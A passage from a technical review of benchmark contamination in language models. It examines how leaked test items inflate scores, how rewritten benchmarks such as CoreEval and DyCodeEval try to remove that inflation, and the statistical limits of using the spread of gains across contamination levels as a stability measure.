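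Longer solutions give the model more chances to make a mistake. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens. On solutions of 400 tokens, it lowered accuracy almost to zero.

The researchers describe this with a formula for the loss at each position in a solution. In most of their models, the loss at token t is approximately

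L_t = E + A · t^(−α),

with E, A and α fitted separately for each model. Later tokens are easier because the model has more of the memorised solution to go on. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reproducing T tokens in a row:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A/(1 − α) · (T^(1−α) − 1)).

If E is clearly above zero, the probability falls exponentially with solution length. With an E of 0.01, it is below 1% after 500 tokens, even if A is zero. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, the probability still approaches zero, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the error per token shrinks fast enough that the probability levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)), however long the solution is. For an A of 0.5 and an α of 1.5, that is 37%.

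Schaeffer and colleagues roughly approximate the effect of sampling at temperature τ by dividing α by τ. A model with an α of 1.5 would then have an effective α of 1 at a temperature of 1.5, and its chance of completing a solution would fall toward zero as solutions get longer, instead of leveling off above zero.

They call high temperature a "truth serum" because it removes the gains from memorisation. But their clean models scored close to zero at every temperature, so the scores had little room to fall, and the experiment doesn't show how high temperature affects ability that doesn't depend on memorisation. A model that solves problems by reasoning can also make mistakes when it samples less likely tokens, so a fall in its score wouldn't prove that it had memorised the test.

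Temperature probably matters much less for the classification tasks that Zhao and colleagues used, because a model that has memorised the label "joy" only has to output a word or a short line of formatted text. They also tested their contaminated models without random sampling, so the inflation they measured shows the effect of memorised labels when the model always gives its most likely answer.

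## Can a rewritten benchmark give steady scores and still measure the same thing?

An evaluator usually can't find out how often a model saw a leaked test or what it trained on afterwards, so it's hard to correct the score. Rewriting the benchmark would avoid the need for a correction. If the rewrite works, memorising the old questions gives a model no advantage on the new ones, and its score stays about the same however much of the original leaked.

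A bad rewrite can also give steady scores. If someone replaced every arithmetic problem in a benchmark with a history question, memorised arithmetic answers would be useless, but the new test would no longer measure arithmetic. A rewritten benchmark has to remove the advantage of a leak and still measure what the original measured.

### How CoreEval rewrites an item

CoreEval, the method that Zhao and colleagues developed, puts recent facts into old benchmark items. A language model does most of the work, in five steps:

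1. It lists the entities in the text, such as people, places and organisations.
2. The system looks up these entities in GDELT, a database of more than 200 million news events since 1979, and the language model summarises what it finds. The search starts at the release date of the newest open model in the study, so that the models are unlikely to have trained on the news.
3. The language model breaks the original text into triples of the form (entity, relation, entity) and uses the news to write new triples in their place.
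4. It rewords the original text without changing the triples. It then writes a final version with the new triples and the style of the reworded text. The original label stays.
5. It checks that the final text agrees with the news and still fits the label. If not, it tries again.

An invented tweet with the label "irony" reads, "Great, Northair has cancelled my flight to Oslo again." The reworded text might be "Northair has cancelled my flight to Oslo again, and what a treat that is." If the news is about lost luggage in Bergen, the final version might be "Northair has lost all our luggage in Bergen, and what a treat that is."

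Zhao and colleagues also use the reworded texts from step 4 as a separate benchmark, and comparing it with the final version shows how much the new facts add.

Five researchers checked 50 random items from the final version and judged 94% to 97% of the labels correct, depending on the task. The prompts are more of a concern. Both rewriting steps use prompts that call for a "really complex and difficult" sentence, which could make the new test harder than the old one. The prompt for rewording the irony tweets includes an instruction to preserve the emotion but doesn't mention irony, so some of the reworded tweets may no longer fit their labels.

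### How much inflation remains?

The table shows the test-only gain, δ1, after a full leak of the test set, averaged over eight models. The models very probably trained on the original items in every case.

| Task | Original | Reworded | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 13.31 | 6.67 | 4.70 |
| Irony | 41.98 | 13.82 | 8.34 |
| Stance | 32.71 | 27.21 | 19.72 |
| MRPC | 21.68 | 8.99 | 1.32 |
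| RTE | 15.08 | 6.26 | 3.93 |
| Average | 24.95 | 12.59 | 7.60 |

Rewording halves the average gain, and new facts reduce it further, to 7.60 points. Just over half of the remaining gain comes from stance detection, where models still gain almost 20 points.

Much of the remaining gain may come from practising the task rather than memorising answers. A gain from recall should grow with the leaked share, but the average gain on the version with new facts is already 6.4 points when only 20% of the test leaks. When the models had also trained on the whole training split, the added test gain, δ2, was 7.87 points on the original, 2.10 on the reworded version and 0.92 on the version with new facts.

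However, a small δ1 on a rewritten benchmark doesn't prove that the rewrite removed only recall. On the original irony test, practice accounted for at least 17 points of the gain from a 20% leak. If all of that had carried over to the reworded tweets, the gain there should have been at least 17 points after a 20% leak and larger after a full one. The actual gains were 15.9 and 13.8 points. Perhaps the models had learned to use features of real tweets, such as slang and hashtags, that the rewriting removed.

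### New settings for programming problems

Unlike a tweet, a programming problem has tests that define the right answer exactly. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) uses this to change a problem's setting without changing the algorithm that solves it. For example, one HumanEval problem requires a function that returns the sum and product of a list of numbers. In one new version, a bank needs the sum and product of a loan applicant's financial indicators to assess risk, and the original solution and tests still work.

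The method first picks one of 50 scenarios, such as fraud detection in banking. It works out the type of each input from the problem's tests, and a language model gives each input a meaning in that scenario. The model then rewrites the description in one to three sentences. Finally, the model checks whether the old and new descriptions mean the same thing and whether the original solution solves the new problem. If either answer is no, the process starts again.

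With 50 possible contexts for each scenario, every problem has N = 2,500 combinations. If the system chooses among them at random, the probability that any two of M versions use the same combination is at most about

1 − e^(−M(M − 1)/(2N)).

For ten versions, this is 1.8%. Even if one version leaks, a model is therefore unlikely to meet the same one again.

The quality of the variants depends on the model that writes them. In a manual check, 95% of the problems written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the originals, but only 83% of those written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku were.

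To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of HumanEval or MBPP. Scores on the leaked benchmark generally rose as the leaked share increased. Scores on new variants and on the benchmark that had not leaked stayed nearly flat.

DeepSeek-Coder was an exception: when 25% of the benchmark leaked, its score on the original problems fell below that of the unmodified model. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had already overfitted to the benchmark, and that a little more training disturbed what it had memorised without teaching it enough to make up for the loss. This is possible, but a quarter of HumanEval is only 41 problems, and fine-tuning on so few could lower a model's score for other reasons. Fine-tuning the same model on 41 unrelated problems would help to tell these explanations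 apart.

The researchers also introduce a new score, DyPass. The usual score for several attempts is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. DyPass@k uses a different variant of the problem for each attempt, so a model can't succeed just by repeating a solution to one familiar prompt.

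| Model | Pass@3 before leak | Pass@3 after leak | DyPass@3 before leak | DyPass@3 after leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The leak almost quadrupled the smaller model's Pass@3, but its DyPass@3 fell by almost a quarter. The larger model's Pass@3 also rose, and its DyPass@3 fell by a similar proportion. DyPass clearly removes the inflation, but its scores aren't quite steady. The fine-tuning may have made the models worse at programming in general. It also seems to have made their answers less varied. Going from three attempts to ten raised the smaller model's DyPass from 0.17 to 0.26 before the leak, but only from 0.13 to 0.17 after it.

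These models are very small by current standards. A more capable model might recognise the old problem in its new setting and reuse the memorised original solution, which still solves every variant. The experiment doesn't test this.

Some evidence suggests that the variants measure much the same ability as the originals. The researchers tested twelve other models that they had not contaminated, and the scores on the two versions fell roughly along a straight line, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the other. But in their comparison of Pass@3 and DyPass@3, all six models without a deliberate leak scored 0.04 to 0.11 lower on DyPass@3. The models' training data may have included the original problems, or the variants may be harder. Chen and colleagues noticed that some variants contain unnecessary information that could confuse a reader.

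### Comparing the results question by question

Average scores can't show whether a rewritten benchmark still measures the same thing, because a model can get the same number of questions right on both versions but get different ones right on each. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares results one question at a time.

Let M be a clean model and D the original benchmark. R(M, D) is a list with a 1 for each question the model gets right and a 0 for each one it gets wrong. D* is the rewritten benchmark, and M_D is the same model after training on the original. The distance H between two lists is the fraction of questions on which they differ. The two measures are

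fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D*)),

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D*), R(M_D, D*)).

Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result on the original and rewritten versions. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model's result stays the same after it trains on the originals. An unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 1 but may have poor resistance. A benchmark on an unrelated subject could have high resistance but low fidelity.

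Suppose a clean model answers only the first two questions of a five-question test correctly, and only the last two after the test is rewritten. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but only the third question has the same result, so fidelity is 20%. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, make the same point with probabilities. If the chance of a right answer rises by δ on half of the questions and falls by δ on the other half, the average doesn't change. They estimate each probability from repeated attempts, because the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another.

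Fidelity should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a model has accuracy a on both versions and its results on them are independent, it will still get the same result on a fraction a² + (1 − a)² of the questions. At 70% accuracy, that fraction is 0.58, so a fidelity of 0.69 would be only 0.11 above chance.

Sun and colleagues applied 20 ways of rewriting to five benchmarks. They started with 14 models, dropped four that showed signs of earlier contamination, and tested the remaining ten, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. They contaminated these models in two ways. In the mild setting, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 general instructions and trained for one epoch. In the intensive setting, they trained on the benchmark alone for three epochs. Each question therefore appeared three times during training in both settings. Contamination raised Llama-3.1-8B's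 score on TruthfulQA by 24 points in the mild setting and 37 in the intensive one.

The table gives average MMLU results for some of the rewriting methods. ITD rewords the questions and answer options and adds some context. MPA does the same but also adds wrong options and changes their order. The analysis extension replaces each question with a new one about how the concepts in the original relate.

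| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Analysis extension | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

No method did well on both fidelity and resistance across the benchmarks. None of the 16 methods that keep the original meaning was significantly more resistant than the unchanged benchmark on all five benchmarks. Replacing words with synonyms, for example, keeps fidelity high but hardly improves resistance. The four methods that write new questions were far more resistant, and the improvement was significant on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them. But their fidelity is lower, because a clean model gets a different result on a third of the new questions.

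When a model gets nearly everything wrong on both the original and the rewritten benchmark, fidelity is high whatever the rewrite has done to the questions. Translating RepliQA's questions about fictional people and places into Chinese raised resistance in the intensive setting from 0.597 to 0.959, with a fidelity of 0.962. But the clean models got almost none of the questions right. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, gained 92.9 points from the leak, so it can't have answered more than 7.1% correctly before.

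Low fidelity is a good reason to look at the questions, though it doesn't always mean that a rewrite is bad. In one science question, the analysis extension replaced a request for the products of a simple reaction with a much harder comparison of several kinds of reaction. MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

Rewording a benchmark does little to protect its scores from the effect of leaks, partly because the answers stay the same. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) leaked 100 items from GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, to four models. Compared with items that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on paraphrases the models had never seen. About three quarters of the gain therefore remained after rewording, though the interval is wide, from 50% to 113%. The paraphrases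 kept the numbers and the answer, so the models could have remembered the answer or learned how to solve that particular problem. In either case, comparing original and reworded scores would miss the gain that remained.

### The same meaning can be harder

Even a careful paraphrase changes some results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases that had passed strict checks for identical meaning, always using each model's most likely answer. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the paraphrases differed from the result on the original wording. A fidelity somewhat below 1 can therefore come from a model's sensitivity to wording rather than a fault in the rewrite.

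Some changes make a question harder without changing its meaning. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) altered the programs in CRUXEval, a benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions. Renaming the variables lowered the scores of seven of the ten models by less than 3 points. Replacing a constant such as 5 with an expression such as 7 − 2 lowered the same seven models' scores by 9 to 25 points, although the programs still did the same thing.

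Replacing the constants probably made the task harder by adding arithmetic. It is unlikely that the change mattered because it kept models from recalling the original programs, since renaming the variables changed much more of the text. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 455 of the 800 programs had constants to replace, and the researchers compared the scores on those 455 with the original scores on all 800.

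In a small leak experiment, Guan and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on CRUXEval for 20 epochs, which roughly tripled its score on the original programs. When they renamed the variables, rewrote the loops and replaced the constants all at once, the leak made almost no difference to the score. But the same combination of changes lowered the scores of the ten models in the main experiment by 13 to 28 points, so it probably also made the test a good deal harder.

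### Why did the stance scores fall?

Zhao and colleagues don't report fidelity for CoreEval, but they give scores on both versions for models they had not fine-tuned. The table averages macro F1 over the eight open models and three commercial ones.

| Task | Original | New facts | Models that scored lower on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 76.3 | 60.9 | 11 of 11 |
| Irony | 60.6 | 61.9 | 4 of 11 |
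| Stance | 60.7 | 43.6 | 11 of 11 |
| MRPC | 69.0 | 80.2 | 0 of 11 |
| RTE | 82.4 | 81.9 | 6 of 11 |

Over all five tasks, the open models scored only 3.6 points lower on the new version. A large rise on MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, partly offset large falls on emotion and stance.

Llama3-8B's macro F1 on the stance task fell from 61.34 to 46.19. Macro F1 isn't the same as accuracy, but if accuracy fell by about as much, at least 15% of the stance items changed from right to wrong. Fidelity on this task would then be at most about 85%, and it could be much lower if other items changed from wrong to right.

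Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons why scores fell on emotion and stance. The models may have trained on these old public tweets, which would have inflated the original scores, or the new items may be harder. Judging a stance depends on context, and new facts can change or remove the clues to what the writer thinks. The request for "complex and difficult" sentences could also have made the items harder.

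Opoku and Banahene write this problem as an equation:

Δ = τ + b,

where Δ is the original score minus the score on the rewritten items, τ is the part that comes from earlier exposure to the original, and b is the difference that a clean model would show. For Llama3-8B on stance, Δ is 15.15. An inflation of 15 points with no change in difficulty would produce this result, and so would no inflation with a rewrite that is 15 points harder. A single difference can't determine two unknowns.

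The other results suggest that rewriting changed the difficulty. All eleven models scored higher on the new MRPC than on the original, by 11 points on average. Earlier contamination could only have raised their scores on the original, so it can't explain the rise. The new sentence pairs were probably easier, perhaps because the rewriting turned some borderline pairs into clear ones. If rewriting can make one task 11 points easier, it could plausibly make another 15 points harder. Opoku and Banahene also cite a reanalysis in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased HellaSwag questions than on the originals.

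Every model lost between 12 and 17 points on the emotion test, although the models come from seven companies that presumably used different training data. A harder test seems a likelier cause than contamination, which would probably have affected the models less evenly. The two versions of the stance test also ranked 49 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, as might happen if the rewrite made the test harder for all of them. But the companies train on much of the same web text, so widespread contamination could also produce both patterns.

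To help settle the question, researchers could ask people to write new short posts on the same topics, label them in the same way, keep them private, and put them through CoreEval. No model could have trained on these posts, so any fall in the score would come from the rewriting. Suppose Llama3-8B lost 12 points after the private posts were rewritten, and the researchers thought the effect of rewriting might differ by up to 3 points between these posts and the public tweets. Earlier contamination would then account for between 0 and 6 of the 15 points, before allowing for sampling error.

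## Why is the spread across contamination levels used to judge stability?

If a benchmark inflated every model's score by the same amount, evaluators could compare models fairly without knowing how much of the test each had seen. Researchers measure the spread across contamination levels to see how close a benchmark comes to this.

Evaluators usually lack that knowledge. Opoku and Banahene point out that nobody outside the lab can inspect the training data for most closed models. Benchmark makers can't determine contamination in advance either, because it depends on what each new model trains on. Angulo and colleagues argue that whoever publishes a score is best placed to disclose contamination, but none of the documents they reviewed addressed all five types in their taxonomy.

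Suppose two equally able models have trained on different shares of a test, one on 20% and the other on 100%. If leakage inflates their scores by 4 and 20 points, the second model will seem 16 points better. If it inflates them by 5 and 6 points, the second model will seem only one point better, and models whose real abilities differ by more than that will probably still be ranked correctly.

Zhao and colleagues measure this with σ, the standard deviation of the gain over the five shares in each sweep. σ(δ1) is the spread of the test-only gain as more of the test leaks. σ(δ2) is the spread of the added test gain. The whole test has leaked at every level of that second sweep, so σ(δ2) shows how much the effect of a complete leak depends on exposure to the training data.

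### Other kinds of stability

The random seed used in training can change a score by several points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. They had already written down five conclusions based on differences smaller than this spread, and had to drop them.

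Scores also vary with the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. But in Messing's own analysis of MMLU, prompt wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in results, and differences between questions for 43.4%. Zhao and colleagues averaged results over three prompts, which reduces this variation, but they don't report how much the three results differed. They also put the test prompts into the leaked training data, so scores might be less inflated with a prompt the models had never seen.

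A method like CoreEval adds another source of variation, because the language model would use different words, and perhaps different news, if someone reran the method. Zhao and colleagues report results for one set of rewritten items per task, so their σ describes those items and not the method in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, since two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second.

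Testing whether CoreEval's results hold for new versions would take fairly little compute. The contaminated models were very probably trained on the original items. If so, researchers could score the same models on five newly generated versions without retraining them.

Researchers draw seeds at random but choose the contamination levels, which affects what σ means. Averaging over more seeds gives a more precise result. Messing separates random variation, which shrinks as researchers collect more data, from sensitivity to design choices, which doesn't. The spread across contamination levels is of the second kind, so σ isn't an error bar, even when divided by the square root of the number of levels. Testing 50 shares between 20% and 100% would give a smoother curve, but σ would not shrink towards zero.

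### Calculating σ

For gains δ_1 to δ_n at n contamination levels (the subscripts here number the levels), with a mean of m, the sample standard deviation is

σ = √[ ((δ_1 − m)² + ... + (δ_n − m)²) / (n − 1) ].

On the original emotion benchmark, the test-only gains at the five shares are 3.52, 6.91, 8.68, 11.55 and 13.31 points of macro F1, with a mean of 8.79. The squared differences from the mean add up to 59.4. Dividing by four gives 14.8, and the square root is 3.85, the value that Zhao and colleagues report. The full results are below, also in points of macro F1.

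| Task | σ(δ1), original | σ(δ1), reworded | σ(δ1), new facts | σ(δ2), original | σ(δ2), reworded | σ(δ2), new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 3.85 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Irony | 4.37 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 2.71 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| Stance | 4.85 | 3.00 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| MRPC | 5.85 | 2.77 | 0.63 | 1.52 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| RTE | 4.11 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
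| Average | 4.61 | 1.96 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Zhao and colleagues write that the version with new facts "consistently achieves lower variance" than the other two. Its σ is lower than the original's in all ten comparisons, though only by 0.03 for δ2 on stance. But its σ is higher than the reworded version's in three of the ten: δ1 on irony, δ1 on RTE and δ2 on MRPC.

These exceptions reflect a limitation of σ more than a weakness of CoreEval. In all three, the version with new facts has a smaller gain at all five shares. On RTE, for example, δ1 ranges from −0.6 to 3.9 points with new facts and from 3.3 to 6.4 after rewording. An evaluator who looked only at σ would choose the rewording, even though the new facts limit inflation more.

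### What can a small σ hide?

The calculations from here on are not in the paper, but they use the gains that Zhao and colleagues published for each share.

If the gain rises in a straight line, σ is simply the slope multiplied by a constant. The shares 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 have a standard deviation of 0.316, so

σ = 0.316 × |b|,

where b is the slope, in points of gain per 100 percentage points of leakage. The best-fitting line for δ1 on the original emotion benchmark has a slope of 12.1, which gives a σ of 3.83, almost exactly the reported 3.85. The same calculation comes within 0.1 points of σ for stance, MRPC and RTE. It is further off for irony, where the curve bends more. For the original benchmarks, σ(δ1) therefore mostly restates how steep the curve is.

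σ gives no information about the height of the curve or its direction, as the δ1 results with new facts show.

| Task, new facts | Mean gain | Largest gain | Slope | σ(δ1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 4.0 | 4.7 | +1.9 | 0.60 |
| Irony | 9.8 | 11.8 | −5.0 | 1.69 |
| Stance | 18.1 | 19.7 | +5.0 | 1.64 |
| MRPC | 1.9 | 2.9 | −1.2 | 0.63 |
| RTE | 1.4 | 3.9 | +5.2 | 1.69 |

Stance has a σ of only 1.64, but the gain is between 15.6 and 19.7 points at every leak level tested. Someone comparing a contaminated model with a clean one could therefore be badly misled by a benchmark that looks stable. Irony and RTE have the same σ, but the gain on RTE rises as more of the test leaks, while the gain on irony falls from 11.8 points at a 20% leak to 8.3 at a full leak.

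The δ2 results for stance show that σ can mislead when researchers use it to compare benchmarks. The average added gain was 9.8 points on the original and 4.4 after rewording, but the reworded version has the highest σ of the three, at 1.14, against 1.03 for the original. Measured by σ, rewording made the benchmark less stable, even though the average added gain fell.

A small σ also doesn't mean that a benchmark is useful. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 open models, recommends looking for benchmarks with both low noise and high signal. Signal is how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones.

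CoreEval seems to preserve much of the difference in scores between models. Before any fine-tuning, the average scores of the eight open models have a standard deviation of 5.3 points on the original benchmarks and 4.0 on the versions with new facts. Much of both figures comes from Llama2-13B, which is far weaker than the others, and without it they fall to 3.3 and 2.1. The new versions separate the models somewhat less, but some of the original differences may come from contamination. Since the models still score differently on the new versions, the small σ across contamination levels isn't just a result of them all getting the same score.

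### How the choice of levels and averages changes σ

Zhao and colleagues calculate σ for each task and then average the five values, which gives 4.61 for the original δ1 and 1.25 for the version with new facts. Averaging the gains across tasks before calculating σ gives 4.57 and 0.44, which makes the new version seem ten times as stable as the original instead of about four times.

The two calculations give different results because the falling gain on irony partly cancels the rising gains on stance and RTE. An evaluator who uses only the five-task average needs the second calculation, while one who uses a single task, such as stance detection, needs σ for that task.

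Increases in some models can also cancel decreases in others, because the reported values match the gains averaged over eight models. The standard deviation of an average is never larger than the average of the standard deviations, so the average σ of the single models is at least as large as the reported one and could be much larger. After a full leak, the gain on irony with new facts ranged from −3.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B to 18.2 for Llama2-13B. Zhao and colleagues don't publish each model's gain at each share, so others can't calculate each model's σ.

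Leaving out the 0% level has the largest effect. At that level there is no leak and no fine-tuning, so δ1 is zero by definition. Adding that point to the five-task averages changes the results considerably.

| Version | σ(δ1), 20% to 100% | σ(δ1), 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.57 | 9.1 |
| Reworded | 1.46 | 4.7 |
| New facts | 0.44 | 2.9 |

With new facts, the gain rises from zero to 6.4 points over the first fifth of the leak, then by only 1.2 points over the other four fifths. The published σ leaves out the initial rise, which is what matters when comparing a clean model with a contaminated one.

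Including the 0% contamination level in the spread is a little harsh, though, because the jump from that level includes any gain from fine-tuning itself. The jump would probably be smaller if measured from a control model fine-tuned without leaked data.

The range of shares tested also affects σ. If scores change linearly with the leaked share, testing shares of 10% to 50% instead of 20% to 100% would halve σ, even with the same benchmark and models. σ values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same levels.

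### How much of σ is noise?

Each point in a sweep comes from newly trained models, so some of the spread is chance. If training noise is independent from run to run, the expected value of σ² for δ1 is

S² + s²/k,

where S is the spread that would remain without noise, s is the standard deviation between repeated training runs of one model, and k is the number of models in the average. For δ2, the second term doubles to 2s²/k, because both of the scores being subtracted come from new training runs at every share.

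With eight models, an s of about 1.6 points would produce the average σ(δ2) of 0.78 that Zhao and colleagues report for the version with new facts, even if the true δ2 were the same at every share of leaked data. They report no repeated runs, so s is unknown.

Other studies suggest that 1.6 points is quite possible. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports results from fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, an older language model, five times on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.93 points on MRPC and 18.22 on one version of RTE. (The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula is for a standard deviation.) The 18-point spread suggests that some runs failed completely. For example, three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would give the same mean and standard deviation.

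Zhao and colleagues used larger models and LoRA, so they may have avoided such failures. But LoRA doesn't remove the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also used it, and their scores from three runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With so few runs, that estimate is rough, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of a real leak. Opoku and Banahene leaked half of a set of 120 arithmetic questions to two small models and trained each model with ten seeds. They measured the gap between each model's scores on the original wording and on rewritten questions, then compared it with the gap in clean models, which had been trained on other arithmetic problems. The leak widened the gap by 4.3 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 2.0 points in SmolLM2-360M. Only the smaller increase was statistically significant, because the gap varied much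 less between clean SmolLM2 runs (a standard deviation of 1.6 points) than between clean Qwen runs (6.1 points).

Some of CoreEval's curves look too smooth for this much noise. On emotion with new facts, the five average gains all lie within 0.25 points of a straight line. On MRPC, the gains miss the best-fitting line by up to 0.7 points, and most of the small σ comes from scatter rather than trend. But smoothness is only indirect evidence of low noise. If every run used the same seed, the models may have shared a lucky or unlucky start, and a different seed could give an equally smooth curve with a different slope.

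The number of test items also limits what small differences in σ can show. RTE has 277 items, so one item is worth 0.36 points of accuracy and roughly as much macro F1. On RTE, σ(δ2) is 0.75 after rewording and 0.44 with new facts, a difference of 0.31 points, or less than one item per model. Averaging over eight models and three prompts allows differences smaller than one item, but every result still depends on the same 277 sentence pairs.

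Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the effect of using one set of questions instead of another equally good set "data noise". Prediction noise is the variation in a model's results on the same questions, and the two add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Wang warns that a graph of a model's score during training doesn't show data noise, since every point uses the same questions. A sweep across leak levels has the same limitation, so its curve can be smooth and still change with a new set of questions. Adding more models doesn't solve this, because they all answer the same questions.

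A model that gets 222 of the 277 RTE pairs right has an accuracy of 80.1%, but data noise gives that score a 95% interval from about 75% to 84%. This is a Wilson interval, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The paper found that the usual formula makes intervals too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For F-scores, which are not simple averages over questions, the paper recommends Bayesian methods. An earlier paper, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), explained how to attach standard errors to language-model scores.

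The change between two contamination levels is more certain than either score alone, because the models answer the same questions and a hard question lowers both scores. Wang shows that on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if an evaluator treats their results as unrelated. Comparing the results problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

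### When σ is useful, and what to report with it

The best argument for σ is that it can be used to calculate how far contamination typically separates equally able models in a ranking. Suppose two such models have different contamination levels, picked at random from the five in the sweep, and both respond to the leak as the average model does. The root-mean-square gap between their scores is then exactly √2 × σ. For the five-task average, that is 6.5 points on the original benchmarks and 0.6 with new facts.

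When two models are compared, inflation that is the same for both cancels out, so it's right that σ ignores the height of the curve. Old public benchmarks have had many chances to leak, so an evaluator may reasonably assume that all the candidates have seen a good part of any one of them. CoreEval's new facts also greatly reduce the average σ(δ1), however it is calculated. This is good evidence that the gain depends less on the leaked share, even if the exact ratio means little.

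The argument is weaker if one of the models may have seen no leaked data. With the 0% level included, the typical false gap is 12.9 points on the original benchmarks and 4.1 with new facts. The argument fails if the models respond very differently to the same leak, as they did on irony.

σ is therefore worth reporting, but only next to the full curve, including a clean control and some shares below 20%. A few other figures make it easier to compare benchmarks. These are the ones for CoreEval's five-task average of δ1:

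| Version | Gain at 20% | Mean gain | Largest gain | Slope, 20% to 100% | σ(δ1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3 | 20.0 | 25.0 | +14.2 | 4.57 |
| Reworded | 8.9 | 11.2 | 12.6 | +4.4 | 1.46 |
| New facts | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 | +1.2 | 0.44 |

The mean and the largest gain show how wrong a contaminated model's score could be. The slope gives the direction, which σ loses. Its value near zero deserves separate attention. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, define contamination sensitivity as

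CS = dm/dλ at λ = 0,

where m is the model's expected accuracy and λ is the strength of the cues related to the leaked material. This measures how much the first small leak matters. Because the average gain on CoreEval's original benchmarks rises fastest over the first fifth of the test, a slope fitted from 20% upwards greatly understates the effect of a small leak.

Their own experiment shows why it helps to report more than one figure. They had copies of a model rewrite and garble 100 test questions, then asked the model to answer from the garbled versions. They reasoned that a model that scored higher with these than with a faithful copy might be recalling leaked material. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its normal score in all nine settings. Qwen3.5-35B did so in only five, but by as much as 26 points. This is fairly weak evidence of contamination, since several garbled versions together may restore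 what each one lost, and the faithful copy may also contain mistakes. But how often a score is too high and how far off it can be are separate questions, and a single measure of spread would combine them.

All of these figures need intervals. Researchers can repeat the whole sweep with several seeds, calculate the mean gain, slope and σ for each repeat, and see how much they vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed at each of two settings to detect a true difference of Δ nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level:

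n ≥ 2 × (3.24 × s / Δ)².

If s is 1.6 points for one model, it is about 0.57 points for an average of eight models. Detecting a one-point difference between two contamination levels then takes seven repeats.

Repeating the runs with new seeds doesn't capture data noise, because the questions stay the same. To include it, researchers can resample the questions many times and recalculate the curve, using the same resampled questions at every contamination level to keep the comparison paired. On a test as small as RTE, a Bayesian model of the item results would be safer, because Bowyer and colleagues found that simple resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow. Researchers should then subtract the training-noise variance from σ² before comparing two benchmarks, since otherwise a benchmark with noisier scores will look more sensitive to contamination than it is.

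## How can the contamination of a real model be estimated and its score corrected?

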